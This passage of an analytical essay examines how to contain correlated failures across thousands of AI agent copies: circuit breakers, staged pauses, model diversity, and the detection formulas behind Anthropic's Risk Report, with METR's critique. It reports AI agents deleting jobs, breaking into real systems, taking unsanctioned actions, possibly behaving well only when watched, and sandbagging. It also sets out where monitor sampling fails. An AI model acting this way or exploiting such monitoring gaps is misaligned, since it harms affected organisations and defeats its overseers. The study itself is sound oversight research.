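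The two sides disagree about March 2020. The WFE found that traders held back just before the pauses. The MWCB Working Group adds that on all four days the index later fell well past a 7% loss without reaching 13%, which suggests that neither level was pulling prices towards it. Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the pauses.

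Four pauses in ten days are weak evidence that circuit breakers work. We can't know what would have happened without them, and both favourable studies come from the exchanges that operate the breakers. But volatility near a limit doesn't prove a magnet effect either, because markets are volatile during large falls anyway. There is more consistent evidence that limits set close to normal price movements cause trouble, as they did in 1997 and in China.

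Copies might rush too if they knew a pause was coming and had a task to finish, though nobody seems to have tested this. The company can remove much of the reason to rush by saving each copy's work automatically and extending its deadline by the length of the pause. It can also hide the current count from the copies, although copies that share an environment may be able to work it out.

A pause also has to reach everywhere at once. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each pause on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged a total of about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. The coding company's pause order should go automatically to every running copy, including those started by other copies.

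### What a breaker for copies would measure

Share prices are a convenient measure because everyone can see them immediately, but Hui Chen thinks price alone is a poor trigger and regulators should look for direct signs of disorder. The coding company has no single measure equivalent to a price, so it would need several.

| Measure | Route it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in the past hour | All three | Engineers may discover a failure hours later |
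| The same rare command in unrelated repositories | Shared trigger | A planned clean-up looks the same |
| Duplicate test runs as a share of all runs | Shared environment | Identical copies send none until they all reach their time limit |
| Copies that change their behaviour after reading the same note | Direct influence | Engineers have to know which behaviour to look for |

For the first measure, the company can calculate how often a limit would cause a needless pause. Its claim allows an average of ten serious failures a day, or about 0.42 an hour. If ordinary failures are independent, three or more will happen in the same hour about 19 times in 90 days, so a breaker set at three would often stop work needlessly, much like China's. A breaker set at five would do so about once every year and a half.

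*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a slower kind of control, borrowed from the engineers who run large websites. An operator sets an error budget, the amount of error it will accept over a period, and adjusts the agents' autonomy according to how much is left. The coding company's budget would be 900 serious failures in 90 days. If its agents had caused 600 serious failures by day 30, they might lose permission to change live systems without approval. This suits the limit on the average rate, but it would do little about many failures within one hour, since 300 failures at once could still fit within the budget.

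A breaker works best with staggering. Suppose the end-of-month job makes 5% of copies fail, the breaker acts at five failures, and the pause order takes five minutes. If every copy runs the job at midnight, all 250 failures happen before the pause. If the company spreads the job over eight hours, the fifth failure comes after about ten minutes and only about eight copies fail in total. Even a job that makes every copy fail would cause about 57 failures with an eight-hour spread and 47 with a ten-hour one. These figures assume the company notices each failure as it happens.

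### The harm of stopping every copy

The CrowdStrike failure did harm because many machines stopped working at once. The outage affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines, and Microsoft attributes its broad economic and social effects to the kind of businesses that use CrowdStrike. Pausing a faulty AI model could likewise do more harm than the fault if hospitals used the model to sort urgent messages or banks used it to check payments.

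The coding company could therefore pause in steps. At the first alarm, it would block deletions and changes to live systems but let copies keep reading, testing and drafting. If failures continued, it would stop assigning new tasks. As a last resort, it would stop every copy, after letting them finish any database change that would leave data locked if interrupted. Pausing in steps gives the fault more time to do damage, however. If copies are exposing passwords or attacking other systems, the company should go straight to a full stop, because blocking a short list of commands may not contain them.

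Some services also need a substitute for the copies during a pause. If copies normally install urgent security fixes, the company needs engineers or a second model that can install them instead, and it should practise the handover.

### Mixing different models

Using several models is the obvious way to make a population less alike. It is aimed at triggers that make copies fail together because they share the same weights. However, it is hard to know which models will fail on different inputs from one another.

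Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue from earlier studies that counting providers or model families "says little" about whether a group will fail as one. They then tested whether anything in the models' writing was a better guide. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared pairs of answers by compressing them, as a computer does to make a file smaller. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, and *xy* is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

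(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 800 together, the distance between them is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8. Answers with similar patterns compress better together, so the distance between them is lower. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of each answer and repeated the calculation, so they could subtract the part of the distance that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

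On ten standard tests, pairs of models whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs. The compression measure did slightly better. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, its correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.22. When Tieman and Markou used it to pick groups of five models that voted, the groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The improvement is real but far too small to base a safety case on. The tests had fixed answers, so the result may not hold for agents working on long tasks.

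A clinical study had more discouraging results. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and formed four groups of three models that answered by majority vote. The groups did better than the average model, but on average they were less accurate than their best member and made more errors that could seriously harm a patient. The best member is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows for certain which member that is until the test is over.

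All three members gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions when they answered from memory, and to 6.5% when they received passages from a medical reference site. The highest figure was 9.0%, for models from three different developers (Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek) using those passages. Three sizes of one developer's model, Qwen, gave the same wrong answer to 5.5% of questions under the same conditions. The difference is only seven of 200 questions, which is too small to show that using one model family is safer than mixing developers. But the 9.0% figure shows that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

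### The case for one well-tested model

Some people would respond to such results by using one model and getting to know it very well, since each additional model needs its own tests. The first two stages of the company's plan that use real copies take 893,000 runs, so five models would need about 4.5 million. Engineers would also learn about each model more slowly. If the population has ten serious failures a day, they can study ten failures of one model or about two from each of five models. A repair to one model's instructions may also not suit the others.

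Wind and colleagues' results partly support this view. The conditions in which models worked, such as their reference material, explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained 8%. When clinicians supplied a short, accurate explanation with each question, average high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. A real hospital couldn't expect so large an improvement, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations. Still, the coding company may gain more from clear instructions and accurate documents than from a second supplier.

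The company's limit of 50 failures an hour makes the argument stronger. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes all its copies fail within an hour. With one model, the company has a 1% chance of 5,000 failures. If it splits the 5,000 copies evenly among five models with independent faults, it has a 4.9% chance of at least 1,000 failures. The failure is smaller, but it still exceeds the limit and is nearly five times as likely. To limit a fault in any one model to 50 copies, the company would need 100 models.

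Dividing the population makes more sense when harm rises steadily with the number of failures, as in Kohli's simulation of false information reaching one supplier's trading agents. It also makes sense if losing every copy at once would be a disaster but losing a fifth would not. For the coding company, a second model is more useful as a reviewer or as the substitute during a pause. The company should choose that model by planting serious mistakes in real code changes and counting how many both models miss.

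### Matching remedies to routes

The coding company can apply most of these remedies itself, but only its supplier can recall a version of the weights. Caps and breakers work inside the company's systems regardless of what outside agents do.

| Remedy | Shared trigger | Shared environment | Direct influence | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release and recall | Yes, if it arrives as an update | Little, because early stages are too small | Little | Dormant faults, dates, and damage already done |
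| Cells | No | Yes, within each cell | Yes, within each cell | Shared weights, and channels nobody knew about |
| Caps on total activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful actions that nobody listed |
| Staggered timing | Yes, if the company sets the time | Yes | Little | Outside events, and work that can't wait |
| Circuit breaker | Only if failures are spread over time | Yes, if copies react slowly enough | Yes, if it spreads slowly enough | Failures that nobody notices in time, and services that depend on the copies |
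| Different models | Partly | Little, if they follow the same rules | Partly, if one resists the message | Mistakes that different models share |

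## Arguing that early incidents will be caught in time

Circuit breakers and recalls help only after somebody notices a problem, and running many copies can make it more likely that somebody will. Suppose the coding company's agents all tend to expose passwords when they are stuck. With 5,000 copies at work, this will probably happen many times, and staff need to notice only one case. They can then correct all the copies together, because they share the same weights and standing instructions.

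A company can't correct its human staff this way. Suppose 20 employees are each planning a fraud, and each will keep trying until the fraud works or an auditor stops it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of discovery, each employee has about a 2% chance of succeeding. Catching one doesn't stop the other 19, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%. If 20 copies of one model made the same attempts one after another, the first discovery would stop them all, and the chance that any of them succeeds would stay at about 2%.

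### Attempts one at a time and all at once

The 2% comes from a formula that Clymer and colleagues give for attempts that follow one another. Each attempt succeeds, gets caught or fails unnoticed, and after an unnoticed failure there is another attempt. If *s* is the chance of success and *c* the chance of getting caught, the chance that an attempt succeeds before staff catch one is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*c* + *s*)

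or P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds)). With illustrative values of 1% and 50%, this is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%.

Now suppose 100 copies act before anyone can respond. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The monitors may well catch 50 of the copies, but by then the others will have already acted.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Say attempts arrive at random at an average rate of λ, and staff need a time *T* after the first catch to stop every copy. An average of λ*T* further attempts happen in that time, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds becomes

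1 − [*c* / (*c* + *s*)] × e^(−*s*λ*T*)

| Attempts across the population | Response takes 5 minutes | Response takes a day | Response takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| One an hour | 2.0% | 23% | 82% |
| 100 an hour | 9.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The argument therefore works when the time between attempts is long compared with the time it takes to respond. If the company doubles the number of copies it runs, the rate of attempts probably doubles too, and the company has to respond twice as fast to keep the risk the same. A shared trigger can move the company from the top row to the bottom row in a minute.

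The formula also assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others, which is doubtful when the attempts come from identical copies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of misbehaviour at all, and an 80% chance that it catches 62.5% of attempts. On average it still catches half. But if the copies keep trying, the chance that one succeeds first is now about 21%, because a monitor that can't recognise the misbehaviour never stops them.

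### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives early detection as one reason its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. For each kind of misalignment, the report treats risk as the product of the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Early detection concerns only the third factor.

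The argument appears in fullest form in the report's Claim 5.1. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out its four steps:

1. If copies try to do harm, they will probably try many times.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where Anthropic has monitoring.
3. Anthropic will then probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, it will probably prevent or limit the harm.

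Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of four conditional probabilities. If each were 90%, the chain would hold only about 66% of the time.

Anthropic restricts Claim 5.1 to reversible harm from use inside the company. Step 4 requires time, which may not be available when harm is irreversible, so a separate claim covers irreversible harm. Another claim covers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly puts less than full effort into its work. This behavior is hard to count as a series of attempts. A fourth claim covers use by outside customers, which Anthropic thinks is smaller in volume and more cautious.

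All of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If they did have them, detecting no attempts would be poor evidence that none had been made. Anthropic accepts that if this claim failed, many of its other claims would too.

### Misbehaviour in most contexts and in particular ones

In the report, "pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough that testers could plausibly have missed them.

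| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic has the least confidence in stopping harm in the middle row, pervasive misbehaviour, even though this kind shows most often and so should be the easiest to catch early. This is because the row covers only misbehaviour that is still unknown. If a disposition appears in most contexts and nobody has found it, something is probably wrong with the methods for finding it. In the example of the monitor with a 20% chance of being blind, five failed attempts that nobody notices raise that chance to 97%. For the same reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*,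 rejects even Anthropic's "somewhat likely".

For context-dependent misalignment, the weak point is step 1. A disposition triggered by an unusual codebase may show only twice a year, or in 500 copies on the day they all start work on that codebase. The total number of attempts could eventually be the same, but only the slow version gives staff time to respond. Mowshowitz adds that the context might be one in which the model has a lot to gain, or is confident that nobody is testing it. There would then be few harmless early incidents to learn from. I think this is the more serious objection, because the argument needs the disposition to show in minor cases before it shows in a major one. Anthropic lists a similar concern among the report's limitations, saying that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

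### Would anyone see it?

Anthropic's automated monitors read some kinds of internal traffic in full and only samples of others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, gives rates of 100%, 25%, 5%, 0.2% and 0.02%. We can calculate the effect on the argument by assuming, for illustration, that a monitor recognises 80% of the attempts it reads and that each attempt again has a 1% chance of success.

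| Share of transcripts read | Chance of catching one attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of catching any | Chance that one succeeds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 25% | 20% | 14 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 4% | 74 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | about 1,870 | 86% |

These figures are too pessimistic for Anthropic, where employees also notice problems, some monitors overlap, and other controls block actions outright. But they show why "many attempts on monitored surfaces" needs a number attached, since fourteen attempts can be plenty or far too few depending on the sampling rate.

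Some incidents have not been monitored at all. In one described in the same commentary, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

Safeguards can also be off without anyone knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months the absence of alarms was not evidence of safety. When Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it still had, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

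### Would anyone recognise it, and how soon?

An incident can go unnoticed in the logs for months. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its old cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before they understood its importance.

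That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

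The result of the wider search and Anthropic's keeping of the records that made it possible both count in the company's favour. But the January incident took about seven months to come to light. At one attempt a week, with the earlier values of *s* and *c*, a seven-month response would raise the chance of a success from 2% to about 27%. Anthropic overlooked these cases until another company's incident prompted it to look, so Mowshowitz argues that it can't be sure it would notice the next kind.

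Recognition is harder still when a serious case resembles minor ones. Anthropic's monitoring passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review. If most of them contain familiar misbehaviour that the company tolerates, a reviewer may mistake a serious case for another minor one. "At least one detected" therefore has to mean that somebody recognised at least one case as serious.

Somebody also has to report an incident to those who can act on it, such as the developer when the copies belong to many customers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers cases mostly from what AI companies have published, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI, plus two that companies shared anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

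### Would the correction remove the cause?

The argument assumes that once staff have found the problem, they can fix it in all the copies. They can send every copy the same fix, but it might remove only the behaviour that revealed the problem and not the disposition behind it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two traits of its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Closing the mistaken internet connection addresses the security failure but not the traits. Anthropic had already described both traits in earlier system cards, so step 3 of the argument had worked, in a sense, but step 4 had not.

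The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 in late July show both the strength and the limits of early detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the behaviour about 90% of the time, which fits the argument's prediction that problems will show up repeatedly. The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the runs ended, but by then the actions had already affected real people and organisations.

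Newer models have since behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why: better training could explain it, but so could models noticing that they are in a test. If a correction taught copies to behave only when they thought they were being watched, it would lower the chance of catching an attempt without changing the chance of success. Test results would seem to improve, but cutting *c* from 50% to 5% raises the 2% to 17%.

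### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

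They are much harsher about the evidence itself. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. Examples in the internal version that the public version omits led them to think the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

In terms of the formula, Jurkovic and colleagues accept the conclusion because they think *s* is small, while the early-detection argument needs *c* to be large. The two arguments can agree today but diverge next year. If more capable models raised *s* from 1% to 5% and monitoring stayed the same, the chance of a success before detection would rise from 2% to 9%. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judges the catastrophic risk from the July models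 to have been low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Limited capability will therefore probably not support the conclusion for long.

The misalignment reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor clarifications and changes to wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

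Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low but not negligible" in its February report to "low" in August. It thought its arguments still supported "very low", but the recent incidents had made it less certain. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and would have no veto over their published analysis. Later reviews may therefore be able to measure the monitoring instead of reading about it.

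### Using the argument for 5,000 coding agents

The coding company can measure most of the quantities the argument depends on. To estimate *c*, engineers can plant harmless imitation incidents in the logs at random times, without telling the reviewers, and count how many lead to a correct response. An imitation that a monitor flags but a reviewer dismisses counts as a miss.

The same exercise measures *T*, and the company should time the whole response. Suppose a copy exposes a password at 10:00, a monitor flags the transcript at 14:00, an engineer reads the flag at 9:00 the next day, and a manager orders a pause at 11:00. The pause takes five minutes, as the company's claim requires, but the whole response takes 25 hours. A drill that tested only the pause order would miss nearly all of that time. At one attempt an hour, the delay raises the chance of a success from 2% to 24%.

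After a correction, engineers should replay the original incident in 300 saved contexts, then test the copies in other situations that might bring out the same tendency in another form. If copies exposed a password to get past a failing test, the engineers could check what the copies do when a locked file or a missing permission blocks them. Someone who didn't write the fix should choose these situations.

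If the results are good, the company could use early detection to support its limit on the average rate of serious failures, since a bad disposition that shows a few times a day wouldn't last long. It could make the same argument about behaviour that spreads slowly between copies. It can rely on early detection for the limit of 50 failures in an hour only where the full response, from the first failure to the last copy stopping, takes minutes.
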